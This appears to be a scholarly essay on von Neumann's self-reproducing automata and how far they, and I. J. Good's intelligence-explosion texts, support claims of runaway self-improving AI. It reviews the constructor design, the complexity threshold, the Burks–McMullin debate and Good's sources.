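# Von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines in arguments for runaway self-improving AI

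## What von Neumann showed about machines that build machines

Between 1948 and 1953, the mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) developed the theory of self-reproducing automata, which explained how a machine could build another of its own kind, or one more complicated than itself. He used "automata" to mean computers and other such machines, and also organisms viewed as machines. Later writers on artificial intelligence (AI) used his work, or were reputed to have used it, to support the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating pace. Does the theory support the claim that AI will improve itself without limit?

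Self-reproduction means that a machine builds another machine of the same design, including the instructions for building more. Self-improvement means that a system changes itself, or builds a successor, to perform better at some task. The two can occur separately. A machine could copy itself forever with the thousandth copy doing exactly what the first one did, while a program that rewrites itself to run faster improves without reproducing. Self-improvement becomes recursive when each gain also makes the system better at producing further gains. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise in machine intelligence that he expected once machines could design better machines than people can.

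### Why he wanted the theory

Von Neumann came to the subject from computer design. He estimated that the computers of the late 1940s had a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of elements, while the human nervous system had some ten billion neurons. He doubted that engineers could close much of that gap by trial and error. In September 1948, he said in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* that people were unlikely to build machines much more complex than existing ones without "a very advanced and subtle theory of automata and information".

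Arthur Burks, the logician who edited and completed von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), says von Neumann saw three obstacles to really powerful computers: the size of the components, their unreliability, and the lack of a theory of how to organise very many of them. Burks connects the work on self-reproduction to the last two. A machine that can build itself is close to one that can repair itself, and self-reproduction is a clear case of something that only a complicated system can do. Burks adds that he does not know how von Neumann arrived at the problem and offers this only as a plausible account. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century, says more definitely that von Neumann saw reproduction and evolution as means of producing complex automata that could solve real problems. It cites a page where von Neumann lists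 research questions but does not state a motive, so this reading is an inference, though it fits both the 1948 lecture and Burks's account.

Reproduction also posed a puzzle. If one machine can build another, von Neumann reasoned, it must somehow contain a complete description of the other machine, together with the equipment for carrying the description out. It should therefore be the more complicated of the two, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it turns out. "Complication" was his informal word for how complex a machine is and how much it can do; he never gave it a formal measure. On this reasoning complication ought to fall with every generation. Yet organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution complication has even risen. He wanted an artificial case, simple enough to follow completely, in which the fall does not happen.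 (He also drew from the puzzle the idea of a complexity threshold, a level below which machines can build only simpler machines.)

### The design

Von Neumann started from Alan Turing's universal computing machine of the 1930s, which can do whatever any other computing machine would do, given a description of that machine. But Turing's machines produce only marks on a tape, and von Neumann needed machines that produce machines. He imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float in large numbers, and asked whether a machine built from these parts could collect more of them from the reservoir and assemble exact copies of itself.

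The choice of parts is a matter of judgement. In lectures in 1949, von Neumann warned that choosing parts that are too large assumes away the problem, because each part already does what an organism does. With parts the size of atoms, the details of physics obscure the problem. Burks reconstructed a list of the kind of parts von Neumann had in mind, using listeners' notes and memories of private talks in June 1948. It has eight parts: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, an organ that welds parts together and one that cuts them apart.

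Von Neumann's machine has three components, which he labeled A, B and C. A is a universal constructor, which can build any machine from the given stock of parts when it receives a description of that machine. The description, which he called I, is a set of coded instructions, in effect a tape, and is also made of elementary parts. B copies any description it receives. C controls A and B in a fixed order. Given a description I, C first has A build the machine described in I, then has B copy I. C inserts the copy into the new machine and separates the new machine from the old one.

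Call the three together D. On its own D does nothing, because it has no description to work from. So write out the description of D, which we can call I(D), and insert it into D. The result is the complete machine, E. When E runs, A follows I(D) and builds a second D, B copies I(D), and C puts the copy into the second D and releases it. The new machine is a D with I(D) inside it, which is to say another E, and it can do the same again. (The 1949 version differs in a detail: B makes two copies and A uses one of them up as it builds.)

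The tape I(D) describes D but not itself, so the machine does not need a description of its description, and so on without end. D is already complete when its designer writes I(D), and B copies I(D) into the offspring without interpreting it. The tape therefore serves as both instructions for A and a pattern for B. *From Idea to Reality* treats this double use as the fundamental feature of the design, which seems right, because without it the puzzle about falling complication would remain unsolved.

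Von Neumann gives the difficulty a numerical form in an unfinished manuscript of 1952 and 1953. He supposes that the machine to be built fits into a rectangle of α by β squares on a grid. Its description lists the state of each square and six further numbers for size and position, with commas between the numbers and a full stop at the end. That makes αβ + 6 numbers, αβ + 5 commas and one full stop, which take up at least 2αβ + 12 squares of tape. The description is more than twice as large as the rectangle, so no machine can hold a description of this kind within its own body. The copier gets around this limit because it can copy a tape of any length while staying the same size.

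Von Neumann also explains in the manuscript why the machine uses a description instead of copying its own body directly. To copy something, B has to probe each piece of it and register the reaction. A working machine would change in response to the probing while B was still copying it, whereas a tape stays the same while B reads it.

### An added part and an inherited change

So far, E produces only copies of itself. Von Neumann then replaced I(D) with I(D+F), a description of both D and another machine, F. A machine with this description builds another D, gives it a copy of I(D+F), and also builds an F. He compared this to what a gene probably does when it reproduces itself and also causes the production of particular enzymes.

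F can be anything that the stock of parts allows, including something far more elaborate than D. The 1949 lecture gives the clearest example (it uses the letter D for the added part, which remains F here). A machine made of A, B and C, with no added part, receives the description of A + B + C + F. It builds A + B + C + F and attaches the same description. The offspring has a component that its parent lacked, so a machine has built one more complicated than itself.

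The extra complication was in the description from the start, and somebody had to write the description. Von Neumann told his audience that they need not wonder how a fixed constructor can make something larger and more complex than itself, because the instructions one has to supply will be larger too. The complication increases only once. The offspring carries an exact description of itself, so when it reproduces, it builds its equal.

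A further step requires the description to change. Von Neumann considered what happens when one element of the machine is altered at random. If the alteration falls in the body of A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to reproduce properly. If it falls in the part of the description that covers those components, the machine will build something, but the next generation will probably be sterile. If it falls in the part that covers F, the machine builds a modified part, F′, in place of F. Its offspring reproduce as well as it did, and they too build F′, because B copies whatever is on the tape. Von Neumann likened this inherited change to a mutation. He proposed including the capacity for such changes in the definition of self-reproduction, to exclude growing crystals, which multiply in a sense but which nobody wants to count as self-reproducing.

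Nothing in the design makes F′ better than F. The copier transmits harmful alterations as faithfully as useful ones, and no component selects between them. Inherited changes are only raw material for evolution, as they are in nature, where natural selection favors the useful ones.

### The texts and who could read them

Von Neumann himself published only one account of his theory of self-reproducing machines, the lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He read it at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, and the proceedings appeared in 1951. He had given three talks on automata that June to a small group of friends at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In a footnote to the published lecture, he asks readers to treat it as a general outline and promises a detailed account later.

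Von Neumann never completed that account himself. In December 1949 he gave five lectures at the University of Illinois and agreed to turn them into a book, but the tape recording was poor and he never edited the typescript. Instead he began a new manuscript in the autumn of 1952, worked on it for about a year and left it unfinished. He died in February 1957. Burks, who had worked with him on computers in the 1940s, edited the lectures and the manuscript and supplied the missing end of the construction. The University of Illinois Press published the result in 1966.

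The two halves of the 1966 book are not equally reliable as evidence of what von Neumann said. The manuscript was a first draft but a publishable one. The typescript of the lectures had gaps, missing words and unintelligible passages, especially where von Neumann had used the blackboard. Burks repaired it using two sets of listeners' notes and frequently had to use his own words. He bracketed whatever was strictly his, but warned that much of the unbracketed text is also heavily edited. An argument that depends on one word of the 1949 lectures therefore has weaker textual support than an argument from the 1951 paper.

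From 1951, anyone with access to a library could read about the A-B-C design, the added part F and the inherited change. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny published a popular article, *Man Viewed as a Machine*, based on lectures that von Neumann had given at Princeton in March 1953 and on the first two chapters of the manuscript. After von Neumann's death, the founder of information theory, Shannon (1958), summarised the work for mathematicians in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*. He described the version with floating parts and the later version on a grid, and reported von Neumann's view that some machines at or above a critical size can reproduce or even evolve. The Illinois lectures and the manuscript were not published until 1966. Before then, readers had to have attended the lectures or know somebody with a copy, as did the mathematician Herman Goldstine, who received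 the first chapter of the manuscript in October 1952. Good, writing in 1965, could therefore have taken the design and the gist of the threshold from print, but not the wording of the Illinois lectures. Only their own texts can show whether he or anyone else did so.

### What he worked out, what he sketched and what he suggested

Von Neumann worked out the grid version of his theory in detail. His friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, had suggested that a framework of cells would be easier to treat mathematically than parts floating in a reservoir. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) explains that writing a complete and precise set of rules for floating, grasping and welding is hard and teaches little, because the motions are too unlike real physics to be interesting in themselves and have no bearing on control and organisation. On the grid, space is an endless sheet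 of squares, time moves in steps, and each square is in one of 29 states. A single rule determines each square's next state from its present state and those of the four squares that share an edge with it. "Building" a machine means putting a region of blank squares into the right states, so that they act as wires, switches and tape.

Within this framework von Neumann posed five questions. Can a machine of some class perform every logical operation? Can one machine construct another? Can a single machine construct every other? Can a machine construct a copy of itself? Can the construction of machines by machines progress from simpler to more complicated types, and from less to more efficient ones? Turing had dealt with the first. Von Neumann promised proofs that the answer to the next three is yes. He wanted existence proofs and did not claim that his machine was the smallest or best possible.

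Von Neumann stopped before he had quite finished the tape mechanism, and his draft contained errors. One error made the signals to start and stop a component collide in a shared channel once the machine was reading about 200 squares along its tape. Burks found two remedies, one of which was never to use the first 250 squares. He judged all the errors correctable, completed the design, and later wrote that von Neumann had "posed and essentially solved" the problem of how to organise a machine that reproduces itself. *From Idea to Reality* puts the machine and its tape at roughly 200,000 squares and dates the first computer implementation, which was somewhat simplified, to 1995. The possibility of self-reproduction is therefore about as secure as a result of this kind can be, but it was shown for a grid whose rule von Neumann chose for the purpose.

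Von Neumann argued the version with floating parts only in outline. The logic of A, B and C applies wherever a universal constructor exists, whatever the parts are. He did not demonstrate that one exists for the floating parts, but told his audience that describing it raises no difficulty of principle. He also set fuel and energy aside, thinking he might add a battery to the list of parts later, and the design includes no way to repair damage. These gaps don't undermine the logic, but they mean that the theory contains no plan for a physical machine and no estimate of how fast one would work or what it would consume.

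Von Neumann offered only a few remarks on the fifth question, evolution. He did not promise a proof, because the question needed a clearer formulation, above all of what "efficiency" means. He noted that machines multiplying on the same grid will come into conflict, and that something like natural selection might follow. He also suggested that a machine could contain devices that alter its own description in response to stimuli it has received, so that its experience would change what it passes on. This is the closest the manuscript comes to self-improvement. He left open how the device would find an alteration that improves the machine, and added that the idea needed "very considerable additional analyses and elaborations" before it became relevant.

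Later summaries tend to credit von Neumann with more than he showed. *From Idea to Reality* says he showed how offspring could perform more complex tasks than their parents, and how inherited changes to the tape could bring this about. The first claim holds if the parent is given the right description. On the second, he showed that a machine can pass on a change, but he did not derive from his design that such changes add up to greater complexity. He took that from the example of living things, where it evidently happens. Shannon, writing with the unfinished manuscript in view, was more careful and made evolution conditional on a suitable definition of efficiency.

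### Four claims

To get from von Neumann's machines to an AI that improves itself without limit, an argument has to pass through some or all of the following:

1. A machine can copy itself.
2. A machine can build a more complicated machine if it receives the description.
3. A machine can itself find the description of a more intelligent machine.
4. Each such step makes the next one faster or larger.

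Von Neumann argued for the first two of these claims, and the universal constructor accounts for both. The third concerns design. Somebody has to write I(D+F), and in his examples either the writer stands outside the machine or the change comes by chance. A more complicated machine also need not be more intelligent. The fourth concerns rates, and the A-B-C design would work equally well if every generation took a thousand years. Each later use of his theory can be tested by asking which of the four claims it needs and which of them its author could have taken from him.

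## The complexity threshold and the meaning of “explosive”

Later writers quote two passages in which von Neumann described his complexity threshold. In the first, at the end of the 1948 lecture, he concluded that complication on its lower levels is probably "degenerative", meaning that a machine able to build other machines can build only less complicated ones. Above a certain minimum level, this is no longer a general rule. Machines that copy themselves, "or even construct higher entities, become possible", and complication can sustain itself or even increase.

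The second passage comes from the last of the Illinois lectures, in December 1949. Von Neumann described a critical size below which synthesis (one machine assembling another) is degenerative, "but above which the phenomenon of synthesis, if properly arranged, can become explosive". He immediately explained that "explosive" meant each machine can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself".

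In 1948 von Neumann allowed that complication can increase, without saying how often. The 1949 passage goes further and describes a series in which every machine outdoes its maker. However, its wording is less reliable because Burks had to reconstruct the lecture text. Von Neumann's own outline for the lecture, which Burks printed verbatim, lists a "surmise" that complication is degenerative, then "qualifications and difficulties" with that idea, and has no entry on explosive growth. He probably did say "explosive", since an editor would have had little reason to invent the word, but readers have to infer what he meant by it from the surrounding reasoning.

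### Why growth seemed impossible

Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that anyone can enter either of two states of mind in a minute. A different statement seems obvious in each, and the two statements contradict each other.

One puzzle is that complication should apparently fall each time a machine builds another machine. If machine A builds machine B, A must contain a complete description of B and the means of carrying it out, so A should be more complicated than B. The same reasoning applies to B and whatever B builds, until the machines are too simple to build anything.

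The other comes from living things, where complication holds steady or rises. Von Neumann thought today's organisms descend from ancestors so much simpler that they could not conceivably have contained a description of their descendants. This counts against the first step of the argument about machines.

He considered one defense of that step, that a gene might hold only a few cues for choosing among a few alternatives because the organism it works inside supplies the rest. He accepted this for the growth of an individual but not for evolution, which started from simple things in lifeless surroundings, where nothing could have supplied the rest.

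The argument about machines must therefore fail somewhere, but, as von Neumann said, people understood too little about how organisms work, so studying them could not reveal where. He turned instead to machines designed on paper, which their designer understands completely.

The mistake is about what it means for A to "contain" a description. A universal constructor carries its description on a tape, which can be any length and which somebody can supply from outside. If the description were instead a fixed part of A's body, A would have to be bigger than anything it built. Turing's universal computing machine had already raised the same puzzle. Von Neumann asked how one machine could be as effective as every other, including one twice its size and complexity. He answered that imitating a machine from its description is no more mysterious than following the instructions in a dictionary and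 a grammar. Someone who can do that can work through a long text as well as a short one.

### A constructor with 1,000 parts

Small numbers make the escape easier to follow, though von Neumann guessed that the real threshold lies in the millions of parts. Suppose that the builder, the copier and the controller have 1,000 parts in total, and that describing one part of a machine takes ten parts of tape, enough to record what kind of part it is, where it goes and what it joins.

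Somebody now supplies a tape of 15,000 parts that describes a machine of 1,500 parts. This machine consists of the same builder, copier and controller, plus an added component of 500 parts. The constructor reads an entry, takes the right part from the reservoir and fixes it in place, repeating these steps 1,500 times. The constructor's own size doesn't limit the number of repetitions, so a machine of 1,000 parts can build one of 1,500.

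A sceptic can object that the tape belongs in the count. The constructor and its tape together have 16,000 parts, far more than the 1,500 in the product, so complication seems to have fallen. Von Neumann raised this objection himself. After describing the builder and the copier separately, he warned his audience that they might still believe he had not broken the principle that complication degenerates. The builder needs a complete description, which on any reasonable view is as complex as the thing it describes. The copier only turns one description into two, and two copies are not of a higher order than one.

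The objection fails once the controller makes the two work together. After the builder has finished, the new machine receives its own copy of the tape, and the count changes:

| | Machine | Tape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent with its tape | 1,000 | 15,000 | 16,000 |
| Offspring with no tape | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Offspring with a copy of the tape | 1,500 | 15,000 | 16,500 |

The offspring now has 500 more parts than its parent, even counting both tapes. This difference doesn't depend on the figure of ten tape parts. If describing a part takes *k* parts of tape, the parent has 1,000 + 1,500*k* parts and the offspring has 1,500 + 1,500*k*, so the difference is always the 500 parts of the added component. In his later manuscript, von Neumann called copying "the decisive step" because it permits reproduction with no loss of size or organisation.

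The next machine will also have 1,500 parts, because the tape has not changed. For a machine to have 2,000 parts, the tape needs another 5,000 parts with the right marks on them.

### Where the longer description comes from

A designer can write the description, but must then work out what the 500 new parts should be and how they fit together before the constructor begins. The constructor saves only the labour of assembly, and it will follow the description of a useless machine as readily as that of a good one.

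A constructor that works from a description can build a machine that nobody has ever built, provided that somebody has described it. Von Neumann also considered a machine shop that inspects any object, lists its parts and their connections, and builds a duplicate. He thought this quite close to self-reproduction, because the shop could inspect itself. But such a shop can never build anything more complicated than the objects people bring to it.

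Chance can also change the tape, and selection can then keep the useful changes. Von Neumann's mutations, however, alter one element at a time. In the example, where every part has its own entry, such a mutation might replace one part with another, but the tape would still describe 1,500 parts. To reach 2,000 by chance, the tape would have to become longer, perhaps because the copier repeated a stretch, and he did not discuss such accidents in the lecture. The additions would also have to help the machines that carry them leave more offspring than others.

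Selection might even favor the smaller machine. A constructor of 1,000 parts that describes only itself has a tape of 10,000 parts, while the larger machine's tape has 15,000. If both work at the same pace, the smaller one finishes each copy first and soon outnumbers the larger. The extra component spreads only if it makes up for the delay.

Organisms show that natural processes can lengthen and improve descriptions without a designer. Von Neumann did not have to reproduce this in his machines to refute the argument that growth was impossible.

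### What "explosive" describes

Von Neumann's explanation of "explosive" concerns only the growth in complication from each machine to the one it builds, although the word ordinarily suggests speed. Synthesis would still be explosive in this sense if every generation took longer than the one before. He gave no length of time for a generation. In the June 1948 talks, as Burks reconstructed them, each elementary part takes one unit of time to respond, but the reconstruction does not specify the length of a unit or how many units a construction needs.

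In Illinois, von Neumann used "explosive" to describe growth in complexity rather than in numbers. He considered growth in numbers in the manuscript of 1952 and 1953, where he described machines that make copies endlessly, while each copy does the same. He noted that the designer would need arithmetical rules for placing the descendants so that no two of them interfere. The population grows, but every member has the same design, so the machines do not become more complicated.

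Von Neumann makes no claim about growth in intelligence in the Fifth Lecture, which contains the passage. The machines he describes there pick up parts, join them together and take them apart. He certainly had the brain in mind, since he had spent much of the previous lecture comparing computers with the human nervous system. "Higher potentialities" could include better thinking, if thinking is among the things the machine does. But that is an inference from his general wording, and his evidence that complication can rise came from the evolution of organisms in general, most of which are not especially intelligent.

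Von Neumann presented explosive growth as possible, not inevitable. He said that synthesis "can" become explosive "if properly arranged", and that producing a more complicated object from a less complicated one "is possible". The condition matters because the design he went on to describe increases complexity only once for each new description. A proper arrangement would have to keep supplying better descriptions, and he did not say how it would do this.

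Von Neumann had modest expectations for real machines. In the Fourth Lecture he said that engineers might not be far from the limits of complication they could reach in artificial machines without fundamental insights into a theory of information. He added that such statements "can sound awfully ridiculous 5 years later". The forecast now looks wrong, but he probably would not have made it if he had expected machines to begin improving themselves soon.

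### A concept without a measure

The argument depends on comparing how complicated two machines are, but von Neumann had no way to measure complication. In 1948 he said that people suspect "in a vague way" that such a concept exists, but that nobody had clearly formulated its properties. In 1949 he called the concept "vague, unscientific, and imperfect" and said he knew no adequate name for it.

Von Neumann informally called a machine complicated to the extent that it could do difficult and involved things, however simple or intricate its structure. For the threshold, however, he counted elementary parts, which he called the crudest possible standard. He guessed that, with one or two dozen kinds of simple part, the minimum number of parts would be in the millions. He admitted that he had no good estimate, but expected that somebody would produce one before long, with much labour.

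The number depends on what counts as a part. The grid machine has a much lower count, at roughly 200,000 squares, but Burks points out that each square is itself a small device that an engineer could build from switches and delays. The two figures therefore can't be compared directly, and neither is a proven minimum.

A more serious difficulty is that machines can gain parts without gaining abilities. A machine could include a device that adds the description of one loose girder to its tape before each reproduction. Its descendants would have 1,501 parts, then 1,502, then 1,503, for as long as the supply of girders lasted. By the count of parts, each machine would build one more complicated than itself, so synthesis would be explosive in exactly von Neumann's sense. Yet no machine in the series could do anything that its parent could not. This kind of growth is easy to arrange but worth little.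 Von Neumann cared about growth in ability, which he had no way to measure or produce.

In the Fourth Lecture, von Neumann said that it is meaningless to call a machine good or bad, or fast or slow, without specifying the environment in which it works. A person, for example, is well suited to life on the surface of the earth but would not survive on the ocean floor. Similarly, engineers knew roughly how to design a computer for typical problems of mathematical analysis, but had very little idea how to design a good one for translating texts. One machine may therefore have "higher potentialities" than another for one task and lower for the next, so it is unclear what a steady rise in complication would consist of.

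Von Neumann told his audience that the threshold would stay in "the realm of vague statement" until somebody defined complication correctly, and that a correct definition would have to wait for worked examples. Physicists, he said, had discussed the simplest mechanical and thermal systems for a long time before they arrived at the right concepts of energy and entropy. He offered the self-reproducing machine as an example to help someone find the definition later, so the threshold is better read as a conjecture with one good illustration than as a theorem. The claim that machines below the threshold can build only simpler ones has less support than the claim that machines above it can avoid this decline. Von Neumann designed a machine that avoids it, but he did not prove that every machine below some size must suffer it.

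### Which problem was he solving?

Scholars disagree about whether von Neumann's main problem was self-reproduction or the growth of complexity. The answer affects how heavily an argument can rely on the threshold. His remark about explosive synthesis is an aside if he wanted to explain self-reproduction, but if he wanted to explain growth, it describes what he was trying to make possible.

Burks presents the problem as self-reproduction, asking what logical organisation is sufficient for a machine to control itself so that it reproduces. He named the 1966 book after this problem because he considered the self-reproducing machine the high point of the Illinois lectures, and because the manuscript that fills most of the book is a design for such a machine. Von Neumann's plan supports this view, since he promised a proof for self-reproduction but not for evolution.

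Burks saw a danger in stating the result this way, because self-reproduction can be trivial. He imagined a grid in which each square is either "zero" or "one", and a square becomes "one" if a neighbor is "one". A single "one" then reproduces itself without having to reach any threshold of complexity. To exclude such cases, Burks required a self-reproducing machine to have some minimal complexity, specifically that it also be a Turing machine.

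Burks's requirement did not rule out trivial self-reproduction, as McMullin recounts in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, the slides of a 2011 talk. In 1973 Gabor Herman described a grid whose cells reproduce as trivially as a crystal grows and also contain the working head of a universal Turing machine. These cells satisfy the requirement, although they are simpler than von Neumann's and shed no light on reproduction. In 1984 Christopher Langton proposed requiring instead that the machine copy its description and decode it in separate processes, as von Neumann's machine does. Langton's own example, a self-reproducing loop on a grid, passes this test. McMullin still thinks the loop is trivial, though his question mark after "clearly" suggests some doubt.

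Barry McMullin thinks these failures show that people were asking the wrong question. His doctoral thesis, *Artificial Knowledge* (1992), calls the search for a criterion of non-trivial self-reproduction "unnecessary, confusing, and ultimately sterile". He thinks it grew out of a "von Neumann myth", the belief that von Neumann cared about self-reproduction as a problem in itself. On McMullin's reading, von Neumann wanted to know how machines can build machines more complex than themselves, in an open-ended way, and self-reproduction mattered because natural selection needs it. This reading also explains why von Neumann wanted the definition of self-reproduction to include inheritable mutation, without which copies could never lead to anything new.

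Luis Rocha takes the same side in his lecture notes at Binghamton University. He says that von Neumann was looking for a threshold beyond which machines could reproduce without outside control and possibly become more complex, and that Burks's book gives a different impression. Rocha overstates slightly when he adds that von Neumann called self-replication trivial in the Illinois lectures. Von Neumann's point there applied only to naive definitions that would count growing crystals as self-replicating.

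McMullin's reading fits the lectures better, since von Neumann opened the subject in both 1948 and 1949 with the puzzle of falling complication and closed the 1948 lecture with the threshold. The manuscript favors Burks's reading, because most of the work there went into a machine that copies itself. McMullin concedes that von Neumann himself seems to have expressed views somewhat contrary to McMullin's reading. Most likely, the growth of complication was von Neumann's larger question, and self-reproduction was the part of it he could prove. This fits Burks's report that von Neumann hoped eventually to study evolution too, on a grid whose rule involves chance.

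The two sides disagree less about what von Neumann established. McMullin argues that showing complexity can grow requires a whole class of machines, ranging from simple to very complex. Each machine should be able to reproduce, and mutations should connect them so that a line of descent can pass from the simple to the complex without going through a sterile machine. Von Neumann's design meets much of this requirement, because if the builder, copier and controller stay the same and only the added component varies, every variant can still reproduce.

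McMullin writes that the conditions met by such a class of machines "permit, though not, of course, guarantee" a spontaneous growth of complexity. They seem necessary for Darwinian evolution to produce that growth, but they are not sufficient. Surveying the field in 1992, he concluded that no artificial system had yet shown substantial growth of knowledge through Darwinian evolution (he treats von Neumann's complication as a kind of knowledge). He also tested a proposal by John Holland for how something like life might arise spontaneously in a simulated world, and reported largely negative results. The tests show that a system can reproduce an idea from biology on paper and still fail to develop when run, but they covered only one simulated world on the computers of the time, so they do not rule out such growth.

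The two threshold passages support only the first two of the four claims, those about copying and about building from a supplied description. They do not support the claims that a machine can find a better description itself or that each step makes the next one faster or larger. Von Neumann found the flaw in the argument that AI systems could never build better successors because a machine can only build simpler machines. This removes an objection to growth, but it does not show that growth will happen.

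## Good's intelligence explosion and its sources

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, went further than von Neumann. He argued that machines would design better machines and that their intelligence would then rise very fast. He developed this argument in four texts between 1951 and 1965.

### From a book review to the ultraintelligent machine

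The earliest text appeared in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951), a section of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. Good was reviewing an introduction to computers by the physicist Douglas Hartree, who kept an open mind on whether machines would ever "think for themselves". Good took this to mean handling symbols in unpredictable but useful ways. He argued that if future machines could do that, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, given the right program and a supply of random numbers. He added that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior once it "could do its own programming". Such a machine might become "a modern oracle", but Good did not suggest that it would produce something cleverer than itself.

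He took that step in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, in December 1958. IBM issued the text in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Most of it concerns the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell shapes apart without detailed programming. Near the end, Good supposes that somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. People can then use it to design an even better one, and "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicts that machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and that people will no longer need to work. He says the machines will determine whether this leads to Utopia or to human extermination, so he thinks it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

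Good also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, only a short time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Earlier in the lecture, Good comes closer to describing recursive self-improvement. He defines learning as changing a procedure in light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method for making these changes is itself a procedure, which he calls "type II". A system can learn to improve that procedure too, and so on upwards, with each level of learning making the one below more effective. But Good used the idea to speculate about the layers of the brain's cortex and did not connect it to the intelligence explosion.

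*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good's essay in a 1962 collection he co-edited, describes a route to the explosion. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow. In a note, Good explains that "explosive" means far faster than ever before in any science. Von Neumann had used "explosive" for machines that each produce something more complex than themselves, at whatever speed.

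Good also considered that a ceiling on machine intelligence might prevent the explosion. Such a ceiling might exist because a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, would be impossible to organise. In that case he looked to specially bred men and women of genius for explosive progress, and suggested they might then find a way past the ceiling. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. An editor's note at the end of the essay adds that some scientific problems may be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

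The famous version appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. The paper is mainly a theory of how groups of neurons store memories and meanings, and the passage on the explosion is short. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argues that such a machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave people far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

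Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to construct human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, and he said Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion that would follow.

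### An argument about design

The argument of 1965 has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

The first step is a definition, and few people would dispute the second. The third follows from them if "even better" means better than the machines that people design. If it means better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, the step needs a further argument, which Good did not state. Since the first ultraintelligent machine is a far better designer than the people who designed it, it should be able to improve on their work. This is plausible but not certain, because the definition compares the machine with one person at a time. If thousands of people spent years on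 the design, the machine would have to outdo all of them together.

Good asserts the fourth step without arguing for it. He says in the 1959 lecture that the explosion will "clearly" occur, and in the 1962 essay and the 1965 paper that it will "unquestionably" occur, but he never explains why one better machine should lead to a rapid series of them. Suppose that the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110, and that each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120. Progress would also slow if the gains stayed the same size but each design took twice as long as the one before. An explosion requires each gain to help enough with the next, and later writers tried to express that condition in equations.

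Good came closest to giving a reason in his estimates of cost. If spending a small percentage more turns a machine with a baby's potential into one with Newton's, or spending twice as much turns an ordinary intelligence into an ultraintelligent one, then intelligence looks cheap to increase. But these guesses concern the step from ordinary human ability to something beyond it, not the cost of the tenth or hundredth improvement. The ceiling that Good discussed in 1962 is an objection to assuming that improvements would continue, and he did not repeat it when he stated the argument in 1965.

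Von Neumann's argument is about construction, and no part of his design works out what the tape should describe. Good assumes a machine that can work this out, and does not discuss how anyone would build what it designs. Good's argument would be no weaker if people built each new machine in an ordinary factory. It therefore depends on two claims that von Neumann did not argue for: that a machine can itself find the description of a more intelligent machine, and that each such step makes the next one faster or larger.

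Good's proposal to teach a machine its own construction is close to von Neumann's idea of giving a machine a description of itself. Von Neumann's machine can follow and copy its description without understanding it, but Good's would have to understand how it works well enough to identify what to change, because people would have asked it for a better machine rather than an exact copy.

They also faced different objections. Von Neumann had to explain how a machine could build something more complicated than itself. In 1962, Good was troubled by the saying that a computer "will do only what it is programmed to do", which suggests that a machine can never be cleverer than its programmer. He replied that computers had learned to play draughts and to prove elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. In one such proof, a program showed that a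 triangle AOB with OA equal to OB has equal angles at A and B by comparing the triangle with its mirror image, BOA. Side OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle at O is the same in both, so the triangles match and the angles at A and B are equal. The proof needs no extra lines in the figure. It is decent evidence that a program can surprise its programmers, but proving a short theorem is much simpler than designing a better computer.

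Good also didn't measure a machine's quality by its number of parts, whereas von Neumann did so, roughly, when he estimated his complexity threshold. In his 1965 paper, Good suggests that it might be possible to educate a well-designed machine of a billion components to ultraintelligence, while a much more carelessly designed one might need ten thousand times as many to be equally good. On this view, a better successor could have far fewer parts than the machine that designed it. Von Neumann's example of growth, in which a machine builds another with an extra component, therefore doesn't show the kind of improvement Good had in mind.

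### What Good cited

Good mentions von Neumann in two of the four texts, and in neither does he refer to the theory of self-reproducing machines. Turing also appears in two of them, but there the connection to thinking machines is direct:

| Text | Where von Neumann appears | Where Turing appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 review | In the label of a circuit notation, "McCulloch-Pitts-von Neumann-Turing" | In the same label, and as one of those who had studied how to program a machine to think |
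| 1959 lecture | In one reference, for work on getting reliable results from unreliable components | Nowhere |
| 1962 essay | Nowhere | In the opening paragraph and the first note |
| 1965 paper | Nowhere | Nowhere |

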